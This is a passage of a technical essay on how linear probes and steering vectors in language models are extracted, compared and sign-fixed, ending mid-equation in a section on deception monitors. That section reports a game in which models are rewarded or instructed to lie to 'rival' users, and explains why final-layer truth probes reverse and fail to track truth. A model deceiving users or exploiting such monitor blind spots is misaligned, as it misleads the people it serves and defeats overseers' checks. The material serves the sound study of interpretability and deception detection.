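A penalty moves the answer between these two extremes. For a least-squares probe, a squared-length penalty gives weights proportional to (Σ + αI)⁻¹Δμ, and logistic regression behaves similarly. In the example:

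| Penalty α | Direction of the weights | Angle from Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 79° | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | (1, 5.05) | 73° | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | (1, 1) | 39° | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, 0.20) | 6° | 0.76 |
| very large | (1, 0.10) | 0° | 0.76 |

Preprocessing has a similar effect. Many researchers, including Mehrafarin and Konstas, first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In this example, the fitted weights then point along (1, 10) for every α when converted back to the original coordinates. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so standardising them makes only part of this adjustment.

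### Weights and patterns

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues, who worked on brain recordings, explained why the weights that recover a signal can look nothing like the pattern the signal produces in the data. Suppose a signal s is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and an activation has two coordinates, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. On its own, x₂ contains no information about truth, and it has a weight only because subtracting it cancels the noise in x₁. The class means differ along (1, 0), which is 45° from the weights.

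Haufe and colleagues convert weights into what they call an activation pattern by multiplying by the covariance of the activations, a = Cov(x)w. Here Cov(x) has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so

a = (2·1 − 1·1, 1·1 − 1·1) = (1, 0)

which is the direction along which the classes differ. In the Gaussian case above, a is always parallel to Δμ.

Mehrafarin and Konstas checked this on 150 language-model probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied a model's activation at one token of its step-by-step reasoning into a second run that had to answer immediately, then labelled the activation by whether the second run answered correctly. The pattern and the mean difference were nearly the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights were far from both, with a median cosine to the pattern of 0.30 in Llama (about 73°) and 0.23 in Qwen (about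 77°).

The 0.99 is partly due to algebra, since any well-fitted probe has to come close to it. The probes' stability is more informative. Each probe had five versions, each trained with a different fifth of the questions left out, so any two versions shared most of their data. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference. Most tasks supplied thousands of activations, so a simple shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap. But activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, and the weights depend on a covariance matrix with over eight million distinct entries, whereas the mean difference needs only two averages.

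The best vector depends on the task. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to identify birds without relying on the background. This required the direction along which activations change when the background changes. The mean difference worked better than the probes they tried, which may select a different direction because that direction detects the background more accurately.

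### Perfect detection by nearly perpendicular directions

When the classes are far apart, many different directions have a high AUROC. If the class means are six standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in all directions, a direction 60° away from the mean difference still has an AUROC of 0.98.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an extreme case in Gemma 2-2B-it. They asked the model about fifty invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and fifty real ones. One direction was the difference between the mean activations for the two groups. For the other, they took the average output-matrix vector of cautious opening words like "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones like "The". Both directions separated invented from real entities with an AUROC near 1, but the cosine between them was 0.11, an angle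 of 84°. Galeone and colleagues conclude that a large class of directions can detect this distinction, rather than a single one. The invented names were easy to recognise, and harder examples would probably rule out some of these directions.

### The null-space argument about steering

Behaviour offers another kind of evidence. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple αv of some vector v to a model's activations and observes how the output changes. If only one direction could produce the change, the experiment would determine v up to its length. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that infinitely many can:

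1. The logits depend smoothly on the activation. For small α, steering on prompt x therefore changes them by about αJ(x)v. Here J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation.
2. The prompts are varied enough that different levels of a trait, such as politeness, produce distinguishable activations.
3. J(x) is not zero, so steering can have an effect.
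4. The rank of J(x) is less than the width d. Some non-zero vector v₀ therefore satisfies J(x)v₀ = 0, and all such vectors together form the null space of J(x).
5. It follows that J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v. To first order, v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and so does v plus any multiple of v₀.

The first three premises are stated as assumptions, and the fourth is introduced in the proof. The proof does not use the second premise. The conclusion follows for a single prompt.

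A steering vector has to work on many prompts, however, and J(x) changes from one prompt to the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition of equivalent vectors requires equal outputs on every prompt, so v₀ must lie in the null space of every Jacobian. For Llama they use a rank of 57. If Jacobians of that rank were unrelated, 72 prompts would cover all 4,096 dimensions, and no v₀ would remain. The exact null space may be tiny even for one prompt. The vocabulary is much larger than d, so the number of logits doesn't force the rank below d. The final normalisation removes one dimension because it discards the length of its input, but that dimension depends on the prompt.

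Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that more prompts don't help if the output always depends on the same small subspace of the activations. They assume this, and acknowledge that they do not verify the link between the null space of the activation covariance and the directions that leave the output unchanged. The rank of 57 comes from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, which describes how the activations vary, not how the output responds to them. Pushing activations along a direction in which they hardly vary may still change the output a lot. The covariance of 200 points also has rank at most 199, so at least 95% of the dimensions would show no variance in any model as wide as Llama.

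### The experiments behind the argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at their middle layers for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector v was the mean difference over fifty pairs of prompts. Separate classifiers scored the steered outputs for the trait. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated |d| below 0.2 as negligible.

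The main test compared steering by v with steering by v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Over ten such vectors per trait, |d| averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and no trait's average reached 0.2. With 100 test prompts in each condition, sampling noise alone would give an average of about 0.11. In a larger run with fifty vectors per trait, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2, and the highest was 0.29.

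How much this shows depends on the length of v, which the paper does not report. Adding a perpendicular unit vector turns v by 45° if v has length 1, but if v has length 10, it turns v by less than 6° and lengthens it by only 0.5%, so a similar output would be unsurprising.

An appendix test with v⊥ scaled to the length of v provides evidence against the null-space explanation. If v⊥ lay in the null space, adding it would barely change the logits, but it moved them 85% to 105% as far as v did in Qwen and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the effects of v + v⊥ were closer to those of v than the effects of a random vector with the length of v were. But v + v⊥ is also closer to v in space, at a distance of ‖v‖ compared with about √2‖v‖ for the random vector. If the model responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the logit changes would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.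 Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, because v affected its logits more than a random direction did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the first principal components, whose cosines with the mean differences ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. The effects of the two kinds of vector differed by |d| < 0.27. They read this as evidence that very different vectors steer equally well, but a weak steering effect would explain the small difference more simply. Three of the ten cosines are negative, so they evidently left the arbitrary signs of the components uncorrected. If the components had steered strongly, about half of them should have pushed the trait the wrong way and produced a large d, but none did. The paper plots scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3 but doesn't tabulate the effect size for v against no steering, which would settle the question.

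In another experiment, on prompts from the original distribution, d was around 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above the threshold. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these values to the higher variance of the classifiers for those traits. But d has the standard deviation in its denominator, so higher variance should make it smaller.

The paper's broader conclusion that a successful steering experiment does not single out one direction is still reasonable, because a test with limited precision cannot distinguish vectors whose effects differ by less than it can detect. The set of indistinguishable vectors may be large, but neither the rank estimates nor the perturbation tests establish its size.

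### Detecting, steering and silencing

People who build safety probes often use one direction for two or three purposes. A direction can detect a behaviour by ranking examples, steer it when added to the activations, or silence it, meaning that removing the component along the direction weakens the behaviour. Steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to change the behaviour, and silencing tests whether the behaviour depended on it. In checks on refusal and sycophancy probes across several model families, directions that detected and steered well sometimes failed to silence the behaviour, or strengthened it when removed. Neither the mean difference nor logistic regression passed in every case. This is probably because the labelled classes also differed in something else, such as formality or length, which helps detection but doesn't affect the behaviour.

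Galeone and colleagues' two detectors also differed in their effects when used for steering. Steering with the mean difference made the model invent more answers about non-existent entities, while steering with the direction built from opening words reduced invention from about 70% to 40%. But removing the component along that second direction hardly changed the model's next-token predictions. They also found that the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

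Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the mean difference with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B for three behaviours. Logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations best on new kinds of text, while the mean difference had more effect on the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. For sycophancy, the mean difference detected best, and a probe that learns which tokens to attend to steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the sycophancy result comes from the data, because the sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word, so averaging over all tokens diluted the difference.

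On one deception test of 54 examples, the mean difference and the logistic weights both had AUROCs above 0.95 when scores were averaged over tokens. But as the steering coefficient rose from −2 to +2, the mean difference moved the model's judgement towards "deceptive" and the logistic weights moved it away. Both shifts were under a fifth of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, and the text the model wrote under steering barely changed.

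*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed that removal methods that rely on a probing classifier can leave part of the concept in place and, in the worst case, destroy all the features that the task needs. Because a probe is only a proxy for the concept, removing the probe's direction may not remove the concept, even if the probe detects it well.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

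Matched pairs help more than a larger amount of unmatched text. Fel and colleagues estimated their background direction from 64 birds, each shown once on land and once on water. Subtracting within each pair cancels the bird's contribution, leaving only the background's. Pairs of prompts rarely isolate a single difference this well. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the statement was the same in both versions and only the system prompt changed, describing the assistant as honest or deceptive, so the resulting direction may include any other effect of those instructions.

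The prompt format also affects the direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well on average. Braun also found that steering was less reliable for behaviours where the differences from individual pairs pointed in different directions, which is also where their average is least well determined.

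Behavioural tests narrow the choice of direction when they record more than one outcome. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed eleven mean-difference directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. The cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, although the effect grew more gradually for some categories unrelated to safety. A count of refusals therefore hardly distinguishes the eleven directions, but the wording of the refusals does, because some directions produced moral objections and others brief expressions of confusion. The comparison is least informative at high steering strengths, where the model refuses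 nearly everything whichever direction is used.

A good steering test would therefore match the lengths of the vectors, report the effect relative to no steering, and use prompts and outcomes varied enough for the candidates' effects to differ. A silencing test also rules out directions that can change the behaviour but that the model does not otherwise depend on. For detection, held-out examples from a different source rule out probes that relied on accidental features of the training texts.

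Some choice of direction will remain, so anyone who compares two models has to use the same extraction method on both. If a team compared logistic weights from the old version of a model with a mean difference from the new one, vectors like those of Mehrafarin and Konstas would give a cosine of around 0.3 even if the model had not changed. The layer, token positions, prompts, preprocessing and penalty need to match too. If cross-validation selects a penalty of α = 0.01 for one version and α = 1 for the other, the weights in the two-coordinate example turn by 68° even though the activations are the same.

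The resampling baseline also depends on the method. A cosine of 0.8 between two checkpoints would be close to what refitting alone produces for Mehrafarin and Konstas's logistic weights, but it would be evidence of a change for their mean differences, which agreed at 0.99.

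## How the sign of an axis is fixed

Using the same extraction method on two models doesn't make their directions comparable if the method leaves the sign open. PCA and the SVD both do. Write the SVD of the activation matrix X as a sum of components σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where vₖ is a unit vector in activation space, uₖ lists the examples' relative scores along it, and σₖ is the size of the component. The proof takes two lines:

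(−uₖ)(−vₖ)ᵀ = uₖvₖᵀ

‖X(−v)‖ = ‖Xv‖

Reversing both vectors of a pair leaves X the same (first line), and −v captures exactly as much variance as v (second line). The sign of each component is therefore free, so ten components have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally correct versions. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, note that only the signs are free when the variances all differ. Components with equal variances can also rotate into one another, which is a harder problem.

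Software still has to return one of the two signs. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, explain that the choice is a by-product of steps taken for numerical stability. They ran MATLAB's two standard SVD routines on the same small matrix and got opposite signs for the first three pairs of vectors. One of the routines has a random component, so its signs may differ between runs.

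### Methods whose labels set the sign

A mean difference doesn't have this problem, because on given data only swapping the two labels reverses it. In a supervised probe, the training loss does the same job. Let y be +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and let s be the probe's score. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), and reversing the probe raises it by

log(1 + e^(ys)) − log(1 + e^(−ys)) = ys

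The average of ys is positive for any fitted probe that has learned something, so the reversed probe fits worse. The penalty on the length of w is the same for w and −w, so it does not affect the sign.

All this assumes that everyone codes the same class as positive. Bajwa and Poesio ensured this by pointing all five of their probe directions towards the class that shows the behaviour before computing any cosines.

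### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are not always available. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a truth probe that might work even where people can't check the answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values:

1. Take a yes-no question and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
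2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the effect of the answer word itself.
4. Fit a probe that turns each activation x into a probability of being true, p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))).

With p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

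L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second rules out the trivial solution in which every probability is 0.5. Training minimises the average of L over all the questions and uses no labels.

Changing w to −w and b to −b reverses the probe, so every probability p becomes 1 − p. The first term of the loss becomes (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², which is the same as before. The second becomes (1 − max(p⁺, p⁻))². If the two probabilities sum to one, 1 − max(p⁺, p⁻) equals min(p⁺, p⁻), so the loss is unchanged. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and so does its reverse, which gives 0.1 and 0.9 and so the opposite answer to the question.

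When the probabilities don't sum to one, the probe and its reverse can have different losses. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, while the reversed probe gives 0.1 and 0.7, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. This difference doesn't help to find the truth, because the version with the lower loss is simply the one whose probabilities sum to less than one. If the two centred activations of each pair are exact opposites, the probe can also be reversed by changing w to −w and leaving b alone. This swaps p⁺ with p⁻, which leaves the loss unchanged.

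Negation can't fix the sign of a truth axis, because a statement and its negation would still have opposite labels if "true" and "false" were swapped everywhere. The word "and" can help because the same swap turns it into "or". Burns and colleagues use this difference in an appendix. Suppose the probe puts two statements in different clusters, so that one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" must give a false statement, and joining them with "or" must give a true one, so the cluster that receives the "and" sentence is the false one. They offer this as a solution in principle. It requires the model to represent the truth of compound sentences along the same direction as that of simple ones, which is a strong assumption given that some early truth probes failed on "not".

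Even the right sign would not show that the probe measures truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy the loss equally well. If each question is assigned any answer, right or wrong, a probe that outputs 1 for the version with that answer and 0 for the other version has zero loss. Researchers still build on the loss, for example in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

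### A few labels, and how to score without them

One way to fix the sign is to label a few questions and keep whichever sign gets most of them right. The number of labels needed depends on the probe's accuracy. In the main tests by Burns and colleagues, CCS averaged 71% accuracy, against 67% for the models' own answers and 84% for logistic regression with labels. At 71% accuracy, a majority vote picks the wrong sign in 15% of cases with 5 labelled examples, 7% with 11, and 2% with 21. The examples also have to resemble the texts the probe will be used on. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so labels from one set would have given the wrong sign for the other.

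Burns and colleagues skipped this step for simplicity. On each test set they tried both signs and reported the better result, max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy). This score can't fall below 0.50, so random guessing averages more than 0.50. If a probe guesses at random on 100 balanced examples, the number of correct answers differs from 50 by about four on average. Reporting the better sign turns a shortfall into an equal surplus, so the expected score is 0.54. It would be 0.59 with 20 examples and 0.52 with 400, the size of most of their test sets.

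*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports inflation much larger than two points. Under this rule, probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Without the flip they would average 50%, because a random w is as likely as −w. Many random directions evidently separate the classes in these datasets, half of them with the wrong sign, which the test labels then correct. The post concludes that the right baseline is the accuracy of random probes rather than 50%. One of the developers of CCS replied, fairly, that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth. A cleaner procedure is to choose the sign on separate examples, keep it, and report the accuracy even if it is 30%.

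### Choosing the sign from the data

Other rules need no labels. The simplest makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive. *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (2021) recommends a version of this rule for brain recordings, where each entry corresponds to an electrode. The rule can point two similar vectors in nearly opposite directions when their two largest entries have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. For example, (0.71, −0.70) and (0.70, −0.71) have a cosine of nearly 1, but the rule turns the second into (−0.70, 0.71), which changes the cosine to nearly −1.

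Bro and colleagues call such rules ad hoc and propose that a singular vector should point the way most of the data point. For activations x₁, x₂ and so on, compute

S = Σᵢ sign(v·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ)²

and reverse v if S is negative. They tried this on 61 fluorescence spectra, resampled 100 times. Before the correction the leading components flipped from one resample to the next, and afterwards they could be laid directly over one another. Spectra suit the rule because their values are mostly positive, so nearly all of them lie on the same side.

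Activations in PCA do not, because PCA first subtracts the mean. Suppose 75 true statements sit at +1 along an axis and 25 false ones at −1. The mean is 0.5, so after centring the true statements are at 0.5 and the false ones at −1.5. With v pointing towards "true",

S = 75 · 0.25 − 25 · 2.25 = −37.5

and the rule reverses v to point at the false statements, which are the minority. If the next dataset has 25 true and 75 false statements, v will point at the true ones. The model hasn't changed, only the mix of texts. With equal numbers S is zero, and noise decides. Bro and colleagues acknowledge that the sign becomes arbitrary when the inner products are close to zero, and that centring can cause trouble.

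The full algorithm also takes a vote among the columns of the matrix, and if the two votes disagree, it uses the sign with the larger total. This makes sense when each column is a wavelength. In a language model, the columns are coordinates of the residual stream, and a reflection can reverse any of them without changing the output, so the column vote is unrelated to what the axis means.

### Reference directions

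A better way to fix an axis's sign is to compare the axis with directions whose signs are already known. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how models decline questions they can't answer reliably. They computed labelled mean differences from answerable questions to three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. They scaled the three differences to length one, stacked them as rows of a matrix and took its leading right singular vector as the shared abstention direction. The vector's sign was arbitrary, so they chose the one that made its average inner product with the three differences positive.

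This worked well in the three main models. The cosines between the references were all positive, ranging from 0.24 to 0.57, so a leading vector that has a positive inner product with one reference has a positive inner product with all of them. The sign also matched the models' behaviour. Adding the vector to the activations raised the abstention rate on the three kinds of question to between 0.78 and 1.00, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable questions.

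Lim and colleagues preferred the SVD to a plain average because opposed references would cancel in an average but not in the SVD. This protects the axis but not its sign, because the sign rule uses the average inner product of v with the references, which equals the inner product of v with their average. If the references cancel, that inner product is zero and the rule cannot set a sign. The average can also hide a disagreement. For example, inner products of 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6 have a positive average even though the third reference points away from v. Reporting each inner product separately would reveal this. These problems hardly arose in their data, since the average and the SVD vector had a cosine of at least 0.99.

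### Averaging vectors with arbitrary signs

Cancellation is a more serious risk when the vectors come from PCA, since each then has a random sign. Take two estimates of a horizontal axis, one tilted up by 6° and one tilted down by 6°, and suppose the software returned the second one reversed:

v₁ = (0.995, 0.105), v₂ = (−0.995, 0.105)

Their average is (0, 0.105). Rescaled to length one, it is vertical, 84° from both estimates. Only the error has survived.

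Garber, Shamir and Srebro (2017), in *Communication-efficient Algorithms for Distributed Stochastic Principal Component Analysis*, consider m machines that each compute a leading component from n samples. They measure the error as 1 − cos² of the angle to the true component. They prove that when the signs are random, there are data for which the error of the average stays at about 1/n however many machines are used. Averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √m, but random signs shrink the signal by the same factor. If every machine's vector is first flipped where necessary to have a positive inner product with machine 1's, the error falls to roughly 1/(mn) + 1/n². The second term doesn't shrink with more machines, so each machine still needs a reasonable amount of data.

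The other solution is to average the matrices vvᵀ, which are the same for v and −v. In the example,

½(v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ) ≈ diag(0.989, 0.011)

and the leading eigenvector is horizontal, as it should be. Fan and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2019. *A Generalized Mean Approach for Distributed-PCA* (2024) points out that a few bad estimates can spoil the result. Nobody has to build a matrix with 4,096 rows to use it, because stacking the vectors as rows and taking the SVD gives the same axis, which is what Lim and colleagues did with their references. The result can then serve as the common reference for the individual signs, as in *Federated Independent Component Analysis via Spectral Alignment and Robust Aggregation* (2025). But vvᵀ describes an axis, and someone still has to find out which end means "true".

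### The absolute value of a cosine

Many researchers avoid the problem by reporting |cos|, which is reasonable when the signs are arbitrary. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, did something similar when comparing the principal components of two separately trained word-vector models. For each component, Zobnin pooled the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words, so that flipping a component's sign made no difference, and counted the words that both models' lists shared.

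When labels have set the signs, taking the absolute value of a cosine hides real reversals. If a labelled truth direction had cosines of 0.97, 0.95, −0.94 and −0.96 with the original over four checkpoints, the absolute values would suggest that it had hardly moved, even though it reversed at the third. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, reports absolute cosines between three directions that all come from labels. The sign could have served as a check there, because a probe's weights should have a positive inner product with the mean difference of the same examples. A negative one would expose a mistake such as swapped labels.

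Absolute values also have a chance level above zero, whereas signed cosines of random directions average out to zero over many pairs. For random directions in d dimensions, the average |cos| is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.0125 for d = 4,096. (The 0.016 given earlier is the root mean square, 1/√d.) In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the mean difference and its covariance-adjusted version had an average |cos| of 0.022. That is less than twice the chance level for d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the study.

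The real chance level is usually higher, because directions estimated from activations lie where the activations vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, a common measure of the effective number of dimensions is

r = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

and r roughly takes the place of d in the formula. With r = 50 the chance level is 0.11, and with r = 10 it is about 0.26. A |cos| of 0.2 would then be unremarkable. The simplest way to measure the chance level is to shuffle the labels, recompute the mean difference many times, and record its |cos| with the direction of interest.

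### Three axes with no consistent signs

Sometimes no choice of signs makes every pairwise cosine positive. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120° have a cosine of 0.5 between the first and second and between the second and third, but −0.5 between the first and third. Reversing the third vector makes its cosine with the first positive but its cosine with the second negative. Reversing any vector changes the sign of two of the three cosines, so their product stays at −0.125 and at least one cosine is always negative.

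| How the signs are chosen | cos(1, 2) | cos(2, 3) | cos(1, 3) | Angle of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector follows the one before | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 60° |
| All follow the first | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0° |
| All follow the third | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 120° |

For three axes in a plane, 60° apart, the average of the vectors depends entirely on the rule used to choose their signs. Averaging vvᵀ gives half the identity matrix, which correctly has no leading eigenvector because the three axes have no direction in common. Such cases can't occur if every vector, once its sign is aligned with some reference, is within 45° of that reference (a cosine above 0.71). Any two vectors are then less than 90° apart, so their cosine is positive.

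The natural way to fix signs across checkpoints is to align each direction to the one before. *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) illustrates why some rule is needed with regressions on the principal components of data that change over time, where a coefficient's history is meaningless because its sign keeps flipping, even if its size stays the same. But aligning neighbours can also introduce a reversal. Suppose an axis turns by 20° in the same plane between each checkpoint and the next, so that every neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.94. After nine steps the axis has turned by 180° and lies where it started, but the aligned vector is the opposite of the first one. If every checkpoint were aligned to the first instead, the vector after nine steps would be unchanged. Damask (2024), in *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis*, describes a similar trade-off between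 two versions of an algorithm, one of which flips signs where the other records rotations through the full circle.

Steady turning in one plane is the worst case. If each 20° turn were in a new direction perpendicular to all earlier ones, the cosine with the first checkpoint after nine steps would be 0.94⁹ ≈ 0.57, and the two rules would agree. A more common problem is a single step with a cosine near zero, perhaps because the checkpoints are far apart. Noise then determines the sign at that step, and any error carries over to every later checkpoint.

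A team without labels can align the chain by both rules, look for checkpoints where they disagree, and then save more checkpoints around any weak link. If labels are available, it is easier to run the same few dozen labelled texts through every checkpoint and set each sign separately, so that a mistake at one checkpoint doesn't spread to the rest.

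## When a probe reads backwards

A probe fitted with labels can also score below chance, even though the labels determine its sign. If it ranks true statements above false ones in the fitting data but its AUROC falls to 0.02 in a new setting, it has probably learned a feature that correlates positively with truth in the fitting data and negatively in the new setting. People who build deception monitors are tempted to take such a drop as evidence that the model has learned to hide or discard what it knows.

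### A game with an ally and a rival

Jayabahu built a small game to separate these readings. In each trial, the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag that equals 1. The user claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the flag. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model answers with one letter, using a code the user supplies, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes from trial to trial so that the meaning of the answer isn't tied to a particular letter.

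| Speaker | Secret bit (truth) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Someone who wants a truth probe but has no confirmed examples of lying would naturally fit it on ally trials, where the model should be honest. On those trials, the truth and the prescribed answer have the same 0/1 labels, so fitting a probe to either one gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, meaning that two candidate labels agree on every fitting example, so no one can tell from the fit which one the probe measures.

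On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, just as reversing the scores does, so for any ally-fitted probe scored on rival trials

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of truth therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The two scores sum to 1 by algebra, whatever the model represents. Jayabahu used this identity only to check the code, and found no deviation beyond rounding error across 751 combinations of configuration and layer.

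### What the probes scored

The obvious remedy is to include rival trials in the fitting data, so that the two labels disagree on some examples. Jayabahu compared probes fitted only on ally trials with probes fitted on both kinds, using the same activations from the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. Some of the models had learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others had only an instruction to deceive rivals. Each run had 1,000 trials, including about 150 rival trials held out to score the probes.

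| Model and how it learned the game | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted AUROC | Mixed-fitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three seeds) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
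| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

All scores come from the final layer and measure how well the probe ranks rival trials by the true bit. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.000, 0.010 and 0.006 on the three Gemma seeds. In Gemma, this probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42, began to fail around layer 24, and was fully reversed by the last third of the network.

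The probes did not reverse on the two models at the bottom of the table. Splitting these models' false-answer rates by the true bit shows that the Llama model told every rival "1" and the Mistral model told every rival "0". Because the bit is random, a constant answer is false about half the time, so the overall rates resemble those of models only partly trained to lie. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, but the answer the models gave did not depend on the bit. This suggests that the reversed probes elsewhere were tracking the answer the model was about to give rather than the one the rules prescribed. A direct test would score the probes against both answers on trials where the model breaks the rules, but the published results do not include it.

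How often a model lies doesn't predict reversal well. Gemma's probe reversed, scoring 0.015, although Gemma lied to rivals on only 80% of trials. An instructed Mistral model, in a version of the game without the letter code, lied to rivals every time, yet its probe scored 0.970. That model played poorly, though, telling allies the truth only 53% of the time. Every final-layer probe reversed in models that were honest with allies at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time.

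Jayabahu also followed three Llama models through training on this simpler version. The final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals on more than 90% of trials, then fell to near zero within a few checkpoints. In the middle layers, the bit stayed readable throughout, with an AUROC of 0.86 or above. Someone monitoring only the final layer would have seen the apparent truth signal collapse long after lying became common, even though the information was still there.

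### Why reversing the sign is not a repair

Reversing the sign of a probe that scores 0.006 does not make it reliable for both allies and rivals. Let t = +1 or −1 be the truth, and let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The prescribed answer is then a = r·t. A probe that tracks a is right on every ally trial and wrong on every rival trial, and reversing its sign only swaps which trials it gets wrong. A monitor could reverse the sign only for rivals, but that requires knowing when the model has a reason to lie, which is much of what the monitor is meant to find out.

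The truth can be recovered as t = r·a, but a linear probe can only add features, not multiply them. Suppose a score αa + βr + γ were positive whenever t = +1 and negative whenever t = −1. The two cases with t = +1 require

α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0

and adding them gives γ > 0. The two cases with t = −1 give γ < 0 in the same way, which is a contradiction. Truth is the exclusive-or of role and prescribed answer, and no linear score built from those two alone can fit it. A mixed-fitted probe that works for both roles must therefore use something else in the activations, such as a separate record of the bit.

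The angles between the two fitted directions support this. If the mixed fit had only corrected the sign of the same axis, the cosine between them would be −1. In four reward-trained models, the cosine was above 0.9 at layer 4 and between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer (an angle of 54° to 58°), so the two fits start out nearly the same and diverge with depth.

It may seem odd that two directions with a positive cosine can rank the rival trials in opposite orders. Suppose each activation has two coordinates, (t, 1.5a), so that the upcoming answer is represented more strongly than the truth. On ally trials a = t, and the mean difference points along (1, 1.5). The score along it is

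1·t + 1.5·1.5a = t + 2.25a

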